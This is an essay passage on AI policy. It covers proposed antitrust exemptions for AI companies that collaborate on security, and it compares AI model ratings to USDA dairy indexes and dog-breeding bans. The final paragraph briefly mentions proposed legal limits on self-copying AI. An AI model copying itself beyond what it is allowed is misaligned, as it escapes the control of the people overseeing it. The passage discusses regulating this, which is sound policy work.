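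Politicians were divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to protect companies that work together on AI security risks. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

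The dairy index suggests a way to coordinate without an agreement between competitors. USDA publishes the weights, and each farmer decides separately whether to follow them. A public body could likewise rate AI models on traits that sales figures miss, such as how often customers regret their purchases. One expert in the Chamber of Commerce's group made the related suggestion that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law.

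Ratings would work best for faults that buyers would pay to avoid. Dairy farmers followed the index because fertile cows made them money, while bulldog buyers ignored a century of warnings. When a fault harms people other than the buyer, developers would probably need a legal requirement, such as the limits on self-copying AI that some researchers propose. A law would also work without an agreement among developers, though it would bind only those in its jurisdiction, just as Norway's ban binds only breeders in Norway.
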